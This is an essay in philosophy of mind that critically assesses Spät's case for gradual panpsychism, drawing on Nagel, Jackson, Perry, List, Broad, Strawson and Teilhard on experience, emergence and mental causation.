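Almost everyone agrees that knowing the physical world takes a knower with a perspective, but it doesn't follow that the physical world depends on one. A map needs a mapmaker, but a river on the map was there before anyone surveyed it. Schopenhauer would object that we can't think of an unobserved river without thinking of it as an observer would. Perhaps so, but this is a fact about thinking. If I imagine a planet with no life on it, my imagining doesn't put an observer on the planet.

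There is also nothing wrong with using a perspective to study perspectives. An eye specialist uses her eyes to examine other people's, and could examine her own in a mirror. If her sight were bad, she might make mistakes, but colleagues and instruments can correct her. Relying on her sight would beg the question only if it settled in advance what she was trying to find out, and seeing well doesn't settle whether seeing is a physical process.

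However, physicalists want a map of everything, so the mapmaker has to be on it. A sufficiently detailed map could show her office, her desk and every cell in her brain. But if she has burned her hand, the map doesn't convey how the burn feels. She also can't tell from the map which of the people on it she is, which is why maps in town squares have an arrow marked "You are here".

### Nagel's bat

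Nagel's bat illustrates the first omission. I can imagine having webbed arms, hanging upside down in an attic and catching insects in my mouth, but this tells me at most what it would be like for *me* to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat.

Nagel also explained why the usual method of science doesn't help explain experience. When physicists discovered that lightning is an electrical discharge, they could set aside how it looks to human beings, as merely its effect on us, and move towards an objective description. But when we want to explain an experience, we can't set aside how it appears to the subject, so each step towards objectivity takes us further from the experience. This argument is the best support for Spät's premise that no objective description includes a subjective perspective.

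Nagel thought that we don't yet understand how physicalism could be true, but he did not conclude that it is false. He compared our position to that of someone who locks a caterpillar in a sterile safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. If nobody has opened the safe, this person has good reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, without having any idea how that is possible.

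Frank Jackson used a similar thought to argue against physicalism. He imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about how people see colours. When she leaves and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. List states the general form of such arguments in two premises. The first is that some facts about experience can't be known from the physical facts alone. The second is that any fact that supervenes on the physical facts can, in principle, be known from them. If both are true, some facts about experience don't supervene on the physical facts.

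Many physicalists reject the second premise. In 1990 Brian Loar proposed that we have *phenomenal concepts*, which we acquire by having an experience and then recognizing it again. In her room, Mary knew about a certain brain state under its scientific name. Outside, she is in that state and forms a new concept of it. Similarly, someone may know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* without knowing that Samuel Clemens did, although there is only one man and one fact. So Mary makes progress, but everything she now knows about was already in her textbooks under another description. Jackson later gave up his conclusion, though not for Loar's reason.

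David Chalmers replied in 2007 with a dilemma for the view that our phenomenal concepts have some feature, K, that explains why experience seems to us to go beyond the physical. His argument uses zombies, which are imaginary beings physically identical to us but without experience. If we can conceive of zombies that lack K, the physical facts explain K no better than they explain pain. If we can't, zombies have K too. But we know what pain is like and zombies don't, so K doesn't explain that knowledge.

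Katalin Balog accepted in 2012 that the physical facts will seem not to explain K. She argued that physicalists should expect this, because when we think of K as involving experience, we use the same concepts whose isolation from scientific concepts caused the puzzle. Her answer is consistent, and it shows that physicalism could be true even though experience will always seem to be something extra. But it gives no independent reason to think that physicalism is true, so physicalists need another argument for that, such as the causal argument.

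### The sugar on the supermarket floor

The philosopher John Perry described a different kind of ignorance in 1979. He once followed a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. After several circuits he realized that he was the shopper. He had known all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he lacked the thought "*I* am making a mess", and only this thought made him stop and fix the sack.

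Words like "I", "here" and "now" are *indexicals*, meaning that what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry's case shows that we can't replace thoughts that use them with descriptions, however detailed. Yet his discovery revealed nothing extra in the supermarket, and only what was in his mind changed. Some physicalists, including Perry in a later book, have explained Mary's discovery in the same way. On their view, she can now think "*this* is what seeing red is like", a thought she couldn't have had in her room.

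Chalmers objects that indexical ignorance disappears for an outside observer, while ignorance of experience doesn't. A store detective watching Perry on a screen would know who was making the mess, and wouldn't be missing anything that Perry later found out. But a colour-blind detective who knew every physical fact about Mary might still not know what she found out about red. Adding indexical knowledge to Mary's books wouldn't help her either, because she already knows who she is, where she is and what time it is.

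This seems right, so Perry's case fits the missing arrow on the map much better than the missing pain. Indexicals alone are not enough to explain Mary's discovery, and physicalists also need something like Loar's phenomenal concepts.

### Subjective physicalism

Howell responds to Spät's premises more radically than Loar does. On Loar's view, an objective description can cover every fact, and Mary only gains another way of thinking about one of them. Howell thinks objective descriptions of a wholly physical world are incomplete, a view he calls subjective physicalism.

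A subjective physicalist can accept Spät's premises and even his conclusion that physicalists' objective description leaves something out. This does not make physicalism false, because physicalism in Howell's sense is a thesis about what exists, not about what a textbook can convey. Once the basic physical properties of the cook's world are in place, the pain must be there too, even if someone who had never felt pain could not fully understand it by reading about the nerves. Spät's argument refutes only the stronger view that he calls physicalism.

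Subjective physicalism faces a dilemma, though. If the objective description of the cook's pain leaves out a property that physics doesn't describe, Howell's view begins to look like Russellian monism, or like the dualism on which physical facts necessitate distinct mental facts. If it leaves out no such property, it is hard to see how the description could be incomplete in any way that Loar would deny. Howell can answer that the same property may be partly accessible to scientists and fully accessible only to the person who has it. But nobody can deduce the pain from the description of the nerves, so he has to accept the connection without being able to explain it.

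Other physicalists have conceded more. Jaegwon Kim, one of the most influential, wrote that physicalism is "not the whole truth, but it is the truth near enough". Knaup and colleagues quote this in their introduction as evidence of physicalism's dominance, but Kim was also expressing a reservation. He thought that the felt qualities of experience cannot be reduced to the physical, while beliefs, desires and the rest of the mind can be.

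### List's first-personal argument

So far the question has been whether we can *know* certain facts only from a perspective. List argues that some facts are themselves first-personal. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some facts about conscious experience are first-personal. They hold from the subject's own standpoint, as when the cook says, "I am in pain."
2. Physical facts are third-personal. An outside observer could in principle state them all without using words like "I".
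3. First-personal facts do not supervene on third-personal ones. The third-personal facts could all be the same while the first-personal facts were different.
4. Therefore some facts about experience do not supervene on the physical facts, and physicalism is false.

The conclusion follows because physical facts are third-personal. If all the third-personal facts together don't fix a first-personal fact, the physical facts alone can't fix it either.

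Suppose two cooks, Ana and Ben, are working in the same kitchen, and Ana has burned her hand. A complete third-personal description covers every particle in the kitchen and the fact that Ana is in pain and Ben isn't. But it leaves out whether I am Ana or Ben, so it is compatible both with my being in pain and with my not being in pain.

This argument has two advantages over Jackson's. It concerns what the physical facts settle rather than what anyone can learn from them, so physicalists can't dismiss it as a gap in our understanding. It also doesn't need a definition of "physical". List leans towards defining the term by physical theory but doesn't commit to any definition, because he needs only the common judgment that physical facts are third-personal. A subjective physicalist might question even that judgment, by saying that some physical states have an aspect accessible only to the person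 in them.

Most physicalists will prefer to attack the first premise. They can say that "I am in pain" doesn't express an additional fact. When Ana says it, it is true because Ana is in pain, which the description already included. The word "I" only gives her a special way of thinking about that fact, as it gave Perry a special way of thinking about the shopper with the torn sack.

Physicalists can also object that the argument would prove too much. A complete history of the universe, with a date for every event, doesn't include which date is *now*. Some philosophers of time believe that there is a further fact about which moment is present, but most physicalists don't think that learning the time refutes their view. They can amend it slightly to say that the physical facts settle everything once we add who I am and what time it is. If I am Ana, at the moment after she touches the pan, then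 I am in pain. Neither addition describes what anything feels like, and dualists need both as much as physicalists do.

List could reply that the amendment takes experience for granted. A zombie in Ana's place would have no first-personal standpoint, so adding "I am Ana" would not settle what it felt. But physicalists deny that such a zombie is possible, so if the argument depends on zombies, it returns to the older disputes, which List himself thinks have reached something of a stalemate. If it depends only on words like "I" and "now", the amendment seems to be enough.

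First-personal facts are also hard to fit into one shared world. Suppose it is simply a fact that I am in pain, and not merely that Ana is. From Ben's standpoint it is a fact that I am *not* in pain, and both can't be facts about one world in the same sense. In other work, List argues that four claims can't all be true: first-personal facts are real, there are other subjects besides oneself, reality is not fragmented into incompatible pieces, and we all live in one world. He rejects the last claim and assigns a world to each subject. Many philosophers will prefer to give up first-personal facts.

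Even if List's argument succeeds, it does not help Spät much. List points out that it also refutes standard versions of dualism, since a description of which souls have which pains is as third-personal as a description of particles. The same applies to a description of what every electron experiences, and gradual panpsychism is also stated from no particular perspective. List adds in a note that his arguments don't depend on how widespread consciousness is.

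### The lived body

Spät traces the neglect of the subjective perspective to Descartes, who separated mind and body and so turned the body into one more object to examine. According to Barthelmeß and colleagues, Spät objects that we experience our surroundings through the body and with it. They give an example from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty. For a footballer in the middle of a game, the field is present as "the immanent target of his practical intention", and he finds his way around it by playing. He doesn't perceive the ball, the touchlines and the goal as separate objects and then work out what to do.

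Philosophers in this tradition distinguish the body that a surgeon examines from the *lived* body, the one a person feels and acts with. The cook can pull her hand back without looking for it because she knows where it is without observing it. Everyone else in the kitchen has to look to know where her hand is.

All this is a good objection to Descartes, or at least to the popular picture of a mind steering a body from inside. It is less clear why it should trouble physicalists, who also reject that picture. They can say that a player's nerves and muscles, shaped by years of training, respond directly to gaps in the defence. A person's ordinary sense of his own body also depends on particular nerves, as the case of Ian Waterman shows. After an illness in 1971, certain of his sensory nerve fibres stopped working, and he lost his sense of touch and of the position of his limbs below the neck.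 He learned to move again by watching his arms and legs, and for a long time he would fall if the lights went out. Physicalists would predict this dependence on nerves, but so would most dualists.

Spaemann's complaint is different. He thinks that when Descartes divided the world into matter and consciousness, he gave up the category of life, which lies between them and had been central since Plato. A sleeping person isn't conscious but is still the same living being who will wake up. Spaemann allows that mental states have material causes, but he thinks physicalists are wrong to use physics instead of biology to explain how living things react. This is an objection to physicalists who expect physics to replace biology, but not to those who hold only that biological facts supervene on physical ones.

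The philosopher Hans Jonas comes closer to an argument against physicalism. He imagined a God who is a pure mathematician and has no body. Looking at an animal, this God would see particles entering and leaving a fairly stable pattern, much as water passes through a wave. Jonas thought this God would miss that the animal keeps itself alive and is concerned with doing so, which we recognize at once because we are alive ourselves. His argument extends Nagel's from bats to all living things, and physicalists can give the same replies. A God who knew enough chemistry could also work out that a cell, unlike a wave, repairs its own membrane, so he would miss at most how it feels to be alive.

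In a passage quoted in Spät's *Gradueller Panpsychismus*, Jonas also concludes that if everything is matter, and matter gives rise to subjects, then matter must be more than the "artificial concept" that natural science has of it. His argument counts against a physicalism that limits matter to what physics describes, but not against the idea that everything is material. It assumes that subjects could not arise from matter as physics describes it, which physicalists who believe in emergence would dispute.

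The appeal to the body also creates a difficulty for Spät's own view. He says we don't know what it is like to be a bat because we lack a bat's body. He adds that we can often tell how other people feel from their gestures and faces, but that this becomes harder with creatures genetically more distant from us. An electron has no genes, face or gestures. If our insight into other minds comes from sharing a similar kind of body, we have no such insight into electrons, and the case for their mentality has to rest entirely on other grounds.

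## Can mind emerge from matter that has none?

Spät's main case for minds in electrons is an argument by elimination. *Gradueller Panpsychismus* sets it out in four premises and a conclusion:

- T1. There are physical properties.
- T2. There are mental properties.
- T3. Mental properties are not identical with physical properties.
- T4. Mental properties are not emergent products of physical reality.
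- F. Therefore all of physical reality harbours mental properties.

An emergent property is one that a whole has and its parts lack. Spät assumes the first three premises, because he thinks the mind–body problem arises only if they are true, and concentrates on T4. He reasons that if mental properties are real, differ from physical ones and did not arise from them, they must be among the world's basic properties.

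### Water and wine

Spät does not object to emergence as such. Water is liquid and can put out a fire, although the hydrogen and oxygen atoms it consists of are not liquid and cannot put out a fire. Nobody finds this mysterious, because the attractions between water molecules explain when and why they hold together loosely enough to flow. Emergence is weak when the parts and their laws explain the new property of the whole, as they do here, and strong when they do not.

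Spät takes his account of strong emergence from C. D. Broad's *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925). A strongly emergent property belongs to a complex whole and to nothing at the level below. Nobody could deduce it from the properties and arrangement of the parts using only the laws of composition that operate at lower levels. Spät argues that experience would have to be strongly emergent, because the sciences explain structures and relations, and no structure seems to yield the subjective quality of experience. He compares getting mind from mindless matter to getting wine from water.

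Spät's oldest reason for thinking that mind cannot emerge from mindless matter is the principle that nothing comes from nothing. Taken literally, it doesn't apply, because emergentists think experience comes from brains. Spät admits in a footnote that he means it metaphorically. He also relies on Spinoza's principle that one thing cannot cause another if the two have nothing in common. Few philosophers since Hume have found that principle obvious. Hume argued that we learn what causes what from experience, and that before we look, anything might turn out to cause anything.

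Spät also says that the emergence of mind would be a miracle, which Hume defined as a violation of a law of nature. He makes strong emergence stranger than Broad did by claiming that an emergent property has no logical or empirical connection with the level below. But the words he quotes come from a passage in which Broad defines "trans-ordinal laws", which connect the properties of one level with those of the next. If it is a law that brains in a certain state feel pain, then a pain in such a brain obeys the laws of nature.

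Another of Spät's arguments, which he takes from the philosopher Ansgar Beckermann, does succeed. If magnetism were strongly emergent, forces that don't follow from the basic laws of physics would sometimes move the atoms in a compass needle, so those laws would be incomplete. Someone who believes that the natural sciences can completely explain everything therefore can't consistently believe in strong emergence. But this refutes only emergentists who, unlike Broad, also want to be physicalists in Spät's strict sense.

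Broad thought that chemistry offered the most plausible cases of emergence, and water was one of his examples. Nothing chemists knew about oxygen and hydrogen separately would have led them to expect the two to combine. Two years after Broad wrote this, physicists began to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics. Water, which Spät uses as a model of weak emergence, had been Broad's candidate for strong emergence, so our inability to deduce a property today is poor evidence that nobody ever will.

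### Strawson's principle

In *Realistic Monism*, Strawson (2006) defends a similar argument but calls himself a physicalist. He thinks that everything concrete is physical and that experience is as real as anything else, so experiences are one kind of physical thing. He argues against the further assumption that matter is fundamentally non-experiential. Physicalists who accept both this assumption and the reality of experience have to say that experience emerges from matter that has none.

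Strawson's main principle is that emergence cannot be "brute". When a new property emerges, the things it emerges from must alone account for it completely. This is a claim about nature, not human understanding. Someone who knew everything about those things, as God might, would see why they gave rise to the new property.

Liquidity meets this condition because we can describe both the molecules and the liquid in terms of shape, size, mass and motion. Similarly, eleven people can make up a cricket team even though none of them is a cricket team. Strawson thinks no comparable account could explain how mindless particles give rise to the cook's pain.

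The usual objection is that vitalists once said the same about life. They thought living things could not arise from lifeless matter, and biologists have since shown how they do. Strawson replies that biologists have explained life only when it is considered apart from experience. If a machine copied a child atom by atom, biologists could explain how the copy breathes, digests and grows, but not what she feels. He could answer the point about Broad's water similarly. Quantum mechanics explains the behaviour of water that Broad could not deduce, but if there is more to pain than behaviour, a better theory of behaviour won't explain it.

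This is a strong reply, although a physicalist may deny that the explanation has to be of a different kind. Strawson's support for the general principle is weaker. He looks for a case as extreme as the emergence of experience and suggests space emerging from things that are not in space. He declares this impossible too, calling his argument an *argumentum a visceris*, an appeal to the gut. But Firt and colleagues describe theories of quantum gravity whose proponents take this possibility seriously. Strawson says that if space did emerge this way, the comparison would have been the wrong one, but then it can't support his view either. He admits that he has "nothing more to say" to anyone who doubts that the experiential must come from the experiential.

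### Identity or basic laws

Many physicalists reject T3 instead. They say that the cook's pain doesn't emerge from a process in the nerves, because it *is* that process. Carruthers and Schechter, in *Can panpsychism bridge the explanatory gap?*, explain why this seems hard to believe, using a version of the appeal to phenomenal concepts. Suppose someone sees a wall that looks red, and then learns that a red lamp is shining on it. She stops calling it red, but nothing she could learn about the lamp, the wall or her own brain would make her stop judging that it seems red. We apply concepts like *seems red* directly to our experience, without relying on any other beliefs. So no description in other terms will entail that something seems red, even if seeming red is a brain process.

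Identity also satisfies Strawson's principle. Once we know that Mark Twain is Samuel Clemens, we don't ask how Clemens gives rise to Twain. Strawson objects that anyone who says that physics and neurophysiology can describe every feature of an experience is denying that there are experiences. This would be a fair complaint against someone who left the feeling out altogether, but these physicalists say that the scientific description refers to the feeling without conveying it. Spät's article offers them no reason to accept T3, so his argument begins from a premise they reject.

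Emergentists accept T3 and reject T4. They hold that certain arrangements of matter produce experience because of a basic law of nature. Strawson grants that particles may have their fundamental properties for no further reason, so an emergentist can ask why a law about experience could not be equally basic. Strawson calls brute emergence a contradiction, a "strictly lawlike miracle", because it would happen regularly although nothing about the matter explained it. The emergentist can answer that the arrangement of the matter and the law together explain it. Strawson could object that experience would then not emerge from the matter *alone*, but an emergentist can give up the word "emerge" and keep the view.

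The better objections to emergentism don't depend on what we find intelligible. One is that a law by which matter gives rise to experience would be unlike any other basic law we know, since it would apply to arrangements as complicated as a nervous system. Another is empirical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Papineau argued in 2001 that a fundamentally new property should bring new causal powers, and that there is no sign of any in neuroscience or cell biology. Emergentists could reply that experience has no effects, but that would mean a cook's pain doesn't make her drop a hot pan.

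### Does panpsychism explain experience?

Strawson's paper appeared with seventeen commentaries, several by philosophers also dissatisfied with ordinary physicalism. McGinn's *Hard Questions* (2006) praises his rejection of brute emergence but denies that panpsychism is either necessary or viable. These views are compatible if, as McGinn suggested in 1989, the brain has some property that explains consciousness but that human minds cannot grasp. In that case, a God who knew everything about matter would see why the cook is in pain, even though no electron feels anything.

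This is a form of panprotopsychism, and Strawson tries to exclude it with a dilemma. If "proto-experiential" means "not experiential, but just what experience needs", he argues, we still can't explain how the non-experiential gives rise to experience. If it means "already experiential in some strange way", the view is panpsychism. The first half of the dilemma assumes what he has to show, that nothing non-experiential could give rise to experience.

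Strawson's example of liquidity helps his opponents. He says that no really new properties appear when liquidity emerges, so if experience emerged in the same way, there must have been experiential properties all along. But single molecules aren't liquid. They have mass, shape and motion, which are enough to make a liquid when there are many of them. By analogy, basic things would need properties that together make up experience, but none of these would have to be an experience. Nagel, who published a similar argument in 1979, was open to this possibility, although he called his conclusion panpsychism.

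Carruthers and Schechter raise a different problem. Even if we knew what it was like to be each particle in the cook's body, we could still imagine a being made of the same kinds of particles, with the same feelings and in the same arrangement, that had no experience as a whole. We could also imagine that every particle in someone's brain had a greenish experience while the person saw red. Panpsychism therefore leaves the explanatory gap as wide as before. A panpsychist might reply that we can't trust our imagination about billions of interacting particles, but physicalists can give the same reply when someone imagines a zombie.

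Goff, himself a panpsychist, replied to Strawson that panpsychists also have to accept a kind of brute emergence, in which the rich experiences of people and animals arise from the simple ones of particles. Strawson thinks the comparison with liquidity works here, since the transition is from one kind of experience to another. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff agrees that this gap may be narrower, because we use the same sort of concepts on both sides of it.

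The gap may well be narrower, but panpsychists still have to explain how many small experiences could make up a large one, which is known as the combination problem. Strawson concedes that his proposal doesn't advance our detailed understanding and offers nothing that science could test. Someone who thinks the whole difficulty is the difference in kind between matter and feeling will still see progress in it, but someone who wants to know why the cook's burn feels as it does will learn very little.

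### From some matter to all matter

F does not follow from T1 to T4. A dualist who believes in souls can accept all four premises, holding that physical and mental properties both exist, that they are distinct, and that the mental ones never emerged from matter because they belong to souls. Spät remarks that his argument doesn't rule out souls, and that someone could believe in both souls and minds in matter. He doesn't add that the premises are equally compatible with souls in a world of mindless matter. To reach F, he also has to assume that people are wholly material.

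Nagel's version of the argument includes this assumption. He says living things are complex material systems with no immaterial parts. Even so, we could infer only that the matter in conscious beings has mental or protomental properties. Strawson recognizes this limit and calls the more modest conclusion, that at least some of the world's ultimate constituents have experiences, "micropsychism". He allows that perhaps only the charged ones do, but he would bet heavily against such a division, which he thinks would amount to a kind of dualism. This appeal to simplicity may be a good one, but it is not an argument about emergence.

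Nagel extends the argument further by pointing out that matter is the same everywhere, since any of it could in principle become part of a living organism. The argument can therefore apply to stones and stars, which consist of the same kinds of particles as people do.

It is much less clear that the argument reaches "all of physical reality". Spät cites an estimate that familiar matter makes up only about 5% of the mass and energy in the cosmos, dark matter about 25% and dark energy about 70%. He uses these figures to show how little anyone knows about the physical, and suggests that the unknown 70% may be fundamentally different from what we know. But this also undermines F. As far as anyone knows, brains don't depend on dark matter or dark energy, so an argument that begins with brains gives us no reason to attribute minds to either. Spät also supports F by arguing that nobody can draw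 a sharp line between things with minds and things without, which is an argument about degrees of mind.

### How a decision moves an arm

Spät rejects souls because of the problem of mental causation, so his solution to that problem also has to supply what his main argument lacks. When I decide to raise my arm, it goes up. Spät describes how two principles, causal closure and causal exclusion, seem to leave my decision no causal role. Causal exclusion says that no event has more than one sufficient cause at a time. He draws both principles mainly from Jaegwon Kim, and they resemble premises of the causal argument for physicalism.

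Suppose the activity of one network of neurons is sufficient to raise my arm. By the second principle, neither the activity of another network nor a non-physical decision can also be a sufficient cause. So either my decision is the neural activity, which T3 rules out, or it has no effect on my arm. Spät accepts this reasoning as long as we think of matter as purely physical. He thinks positing souls makes things worse, and asks why a soul that can act on its own brain can't also act on someone else's body, a stone or a telephone.

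His solution is to deny that anything is purely physical. Every event has a mental pole and a physical pole, all the way down to elementary particles. Two-sided events in my cells and neurons make up my decision, which is also two-sided and causes the two-sided event of my arm going up, so the decision never has to act on something with no mental side. Spät quotes the American philosopher Charles Hartshorne, who wrote that "We have feelings that cells can feel". No energy has to enter the physical world from outside, so the panpsychist can accept that total energy is constant.

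Treating the mental and the physical as two sides of one event would remove the difficulty of understanding how such different things as thoughts and cells can interact. But the exclusion argument doesn't depend on that difficulty. It concerns whether the mental side of an event makes any difference to where my arm goes. If the physical side is sufficient, the mental side seems as redundant as a soul would be. If it isn't sufficient, closure is false, and physiologists should be able to find movements that physical causes don't fully explain. Even if the two sides are inseparable, the mental side could still make no difference, just as a brick's colour always comes with its weight but does nothing to tip a scale.

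Russellian panpsychists have a better answer, because they identify physical properties such as mass with forms of experience, so the two don't compete to cause the same effects. Spät comes close to this in his reply to the objection from causal closure, where he says that scientists can tell us the density, boiling point and heat capacity of water, but not what water is. If he developed this idea fully, the mental would be what the physical is in itself, and T3 would mean only that experiences are not identical with physical properties *as physics describes them*. Panpsychism would then have an advantage over dualism, but not over a physicalism that rejects T3, since a pain that is a process in the nerves can also move an arm.

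A second exclusion problem concerns size. If events in my particles and cells are sufficient to raise my arm, it is unclear what my decision as a whole contributes. Spät says that the lower-level events *constitute* the decision. A party consists in people talking and dancing, and it can keep the neighbours awake without being a cause in addition to the guests. My decision could move my arm in the same way if small experiences can make up a large one as guests make up a party, but Carruthers and Schechter doubt that they can.

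Alternatively, a panpsychist could say that my consciousness is something new, which emerges from the particles by a special law. Spät sometimes leans this way, as when he writes that consciousness exerts its own influence on the cells and the whole organism. Goff points out that this view seems to face the same exclusion problem as dualism. He also reports a reply from Mørch, who thinks the evidence for closure may show only that bodily movements have physical causes, not that all the causes are microscopic, so a conscious state of the whole brain could be one of them. This position is consistent, but Papineau's objection to emergentism applies to it too, because the brain as a whole should be able to do things that neuroscientists couldn't predict from its parts.

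Mørch has also defended an argument that begins with how causation feels. Hume held that we never perceive a necessary connection between a cause and its effect, but Mørch thinks that when we attend to a pain, we can see that it must make us try to avoid it. William James had suggested that if we took such cases as our model of causation, we would have to attribute an inner, experiential side to physical causes too. People with pain asymbolia, a rare condition, say that they feel pain but don't mind it or try to escape it. Mørch can reply that they lack the unpleasantness that normally makes people avoid pain. But even if she is right about pain, her argument still draws a conclusion about magnets and billiard balls from the few causes that we feel.

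## Does mind come in degrees?

Spät tries to complete his argument by elimination, which covered only the matter in conscious beings, by claiming that mind comes in degrees. If mind fades gradually from people down to particles, nobody can draw a line below which matter has no mind. But we need to know what "mind" refers to before we can say that mind comes in degrees.

### Mind as information processing

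*Gradueller Panpsychismus* defines mind, "in a very broad sense", as the ability to process information. Spät borrows his account of information from Gregory Bateson, an anthropologist who worked on self-regulating systems and called a bit of information "a difference which makes a difference". A coin toss has two possible outcomes, so it provides one bit if something else depends on the result.

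Spät's scale begins with the electron, which in his view registers its surroundings in a purely yes-or-no way. Cells rank higher because they respond to many kinds of stimulus, followed by animals that perceive their surroundings consciously, and then human beings, who can also reflect on themselves. Barthelmeß and colleagues add that a system in which several differences occur at once must select among them, which they describe as a decision.

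Spät doesn't say what the electron's yes or no consists in. A measurement of its spin gives one of two results, but an electron in an electric field accelerates in proportion to the strength of the field. Both responses involve information in Bateson's sense, because a difference outside the electron makes a difference to it. The same is true of a stone that rolls faster down a steeper slope.

The philosopher John Searle objects that information, in the engineer Claude Shannon's sense, depends on an observer, whereas consciousness doesn't. Tree rings, for example, are information about the tree's age only for someone who can count them. Spät can reply that the slope makes a difference to the stone whether or not anyone is watching. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi reply similarly, counting only differences that a system makes to itself. But on Spät's broader definition,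 "everything has a mind" means little more than "everything is affected by something", and physicalists can accept that.

Bateson didn't draw Spät's conclusion. In a footnote quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Gregory Bateson*, he denied that single atoms must have a mental character and wrote, "I see the mental as a function only of complex relationship." According to *Angels Fear Revisited* (2013), Bateson used "mind" for material systems that can correct themselves. His conditions included interacting parts and circular chains of causes. A heating system with a thermostat might meet several of these, but an electron, which has no parts as far as physicists know, fails the first. Spät can use a looser definition, but he can't cite Bateson in support of minds in electrons.

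### The inside and outside of things

Spät takes the idea of a graded mind from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist whose main work, *Le Phénomène humain*, appeared in 1955. Teilhard thought everything consists of one "stuff of the universe", which has a physical outside and a mental inside at every place and time. He used "consciousness" for any kind of inside, from the simplest inner sensation to human thought.

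He argued that whatever looks like an exception in nature is only the visible extreme of something present everywhere. Every body gives off radiation, for example, though we see only very hot ones glow. Consciousness, which we notice only in complex animals, should likewise be present in a faint form in all matter. The comparison is a good one, but some properties are absent until conditions reach a threshold. Some metals lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, but are not slightly superconducting at room temperature.

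Teilhard's law of complexity and consciousness holds that a consciousness is more perfect when the matter that goes with it is richer and better organized. Having many parts is not enough. Half a heap of sand is still a heap, but a cell that loses half its molecules dies. Teilhard therefore counted atoms, molecules and cells as true unities, and drops of water, the Earth and the Sun as false ones. Gradual panpsychists can use this distinction to deny that stones have minds of their own while holding that the particles in them do.

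Spät illustrates organized complexity with two sequences of sixteen numbers. One contains only 1s. The other begins 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and continues to 610, and each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. The second sequence is varied but unified by a rule. However, a short instruction can generate either sequence, so the example doesn't show how much more complex the second one is.

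Spät compares the relation between inside and outside to the two surfaces of a balloon. Nobody can remove the whole inner surface without destroying the outer one, and both grow together when the balloon is inflated. Likewise, on this view, if a thing's physical complexity grows by some factor, its mental complexity grows by the same factor.

Spät points to pain as evidence that the two sides correspond. When someone cuts a finger, a sharp pain comes first and a dull one follows. The nerve fibres that cause the sharp pain conduct signals at 12 to 30 metres per second, and those that cause the dull pain at 0.5 to 2. He also cites the psychologist Stanley Stevens, who found that felt intensity S is related to a stimulus's physical intensity I by a power law, S = kIᵃ, where k is a constant and the exponent a varies with the kind of stimulus.

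Spät describes this relation as logarithmic, but that was Gustav Fechner's older law. Stevens's law fits the balloon comparison badly, because the inside and the outside grow together but not by the same factor. Stevens estimated an exponent of about 3.5 for electric shocks and about a third for the brightness of a light, so doubling the current makes a shock feel about eleven times as strong (2³·⁵ ≈ 11.3), while doubling the light makes it look only about a quarter brighter. Stevens also compared sensations with stimuli, not with the complexity of brains. Physicalists and panpsychists both expect pains to vary with nerves.

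The balloon doesn't include the most speculative part of Teilhard's theory. He distinguished ordinary physical energy, which he called "tangential", from a "radial" energy that draws matter towards greater complexity, against its tendency to disorder. Spät adopts this idea. But living things can become more ordered without any such energy, because sunlight reaches the Earth in a more ordered form than the heat the Earth gives off, so total disorder still increases. In a scathing 1961 review, the biologist Peter Medawar complained that Teilhard used words like "energy" metaphorically while keeping the authority of their scientific meaning. If radial energy moved matter, physicists should be able to detect it, but Spät says his view leaves the laws of nature as they are.

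### Two meanings of "mind"

Spät's definition covers both conscious experience and processes that he calls nonconscious. He thinks it unlikely that *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, has conscious experiences, and he attributes a "nonconscious experiencing" of their surroundings to bacteria. His conclusion that all physical reality has mental properties could therefore mean that everything processes information or that everything has some form of experience. His argument by elimination works only if "mental" has the same meaning throughout.

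| Claim | If "mental" means information processing | If "mental" means experience |
|---|---|---|
| Mental properties are not identical with physical ones. | This is doubtful, since engineers can say in physical terms how a thermostat responds to a cold room. | This is a serious position, though many physicalists reject it. |
| Mental properties do not emerge from matter that lacks them. | This is false of many cases. The parts of a pocket calculator explain how it adds, and none of them can add. | This is a serious position, though emergentists reject it. |
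| Mental properties are everywhere. | This is plausible. | This is not obvious, and Spät seems to doubt it himself. |

The argument seems to depend on a change of meaning, because its premises are plausible when they are about experience and its conclusion is plausible when it is about information.

Spät could answer that the two are connected, because conscious experience is an amplified form of what is already present in cells and particles. He compares this amplification to a laser, which concentrates scattered light into a bright point. If what gets amplified is already a faint kind of experience, then electrons have experiences, and he should not call their mental properties nonconscious. If it is not, then experience comes from something that isn't experience, which would be panprotopsychism at best and emergence at worst.

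Spät's text can be read either way. He quotes with approval Tononi's claim that even a photodiode, a simple light sensor, has one bit of consciousness, but he also writes that our consciousness can arise only when complexity reaches a certain threshold. The two claims are compatible if the threshold applies only to human consciousness, but a threshold for consciousness of any kind would be exactly the sort of line he says nobody can draw.

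Whitehead, whose theory builds the world from momentary events, avoided the ambiguity by attributing experience to everything, including "the most trivial puff of existence in far-off empty space". As Segall explains in *The Varieties of Physicalist Ontology* (2020), David Ray Griffin named this view "panexperientialism" because "panpsychism" suggests a higher consciousness that lasts through time. A panpsychist who openly attributes experience to everything is consistent, but can no longer support that conclusion by pointing out that everything processes information.

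### One more part

Spät argues from continuity that mind has no lower limit. If a thing with *n* parts has no mental properties, he asks, how could a thing with *n* + 1 parts suddenly have a mind? Hans Jonas similarly asked where we could draw a line with "zero" inwardness on one side and "one" on the other.

The argument became popular soon after Darwin. In the 1870s the English mathematician William Clifford argued that nobody can point to the place in our line of descent where consciousness first appeared. He concluded that even a moving molecule, though it has no consciousness, has "a small piece of mind-stuff". Spät also quotes William James, who wrote in 1890 that if evolution is to work smoothly, consciousness must have been "present at the very origin of things". But James was stating the case for a theory that he later attacked in the same chapter, arguing that small minds can't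 add up to a large one.

The continuity argument for panpsychism resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. A million grains of sand make a heap, and removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. If we apply this rule 999,999 times, we have to conclude that a single grain is a heap. Something must be wrong with the rule, although philosophers disagree about what. According to the continuity argument, removing one particle from a brain likewise never turns a conscious thing into an unconscious one, so a single particle must be conscious. If this were a good argument, it would also show that single atoms are alive, since nobody can say which molecule completed the first living cell.

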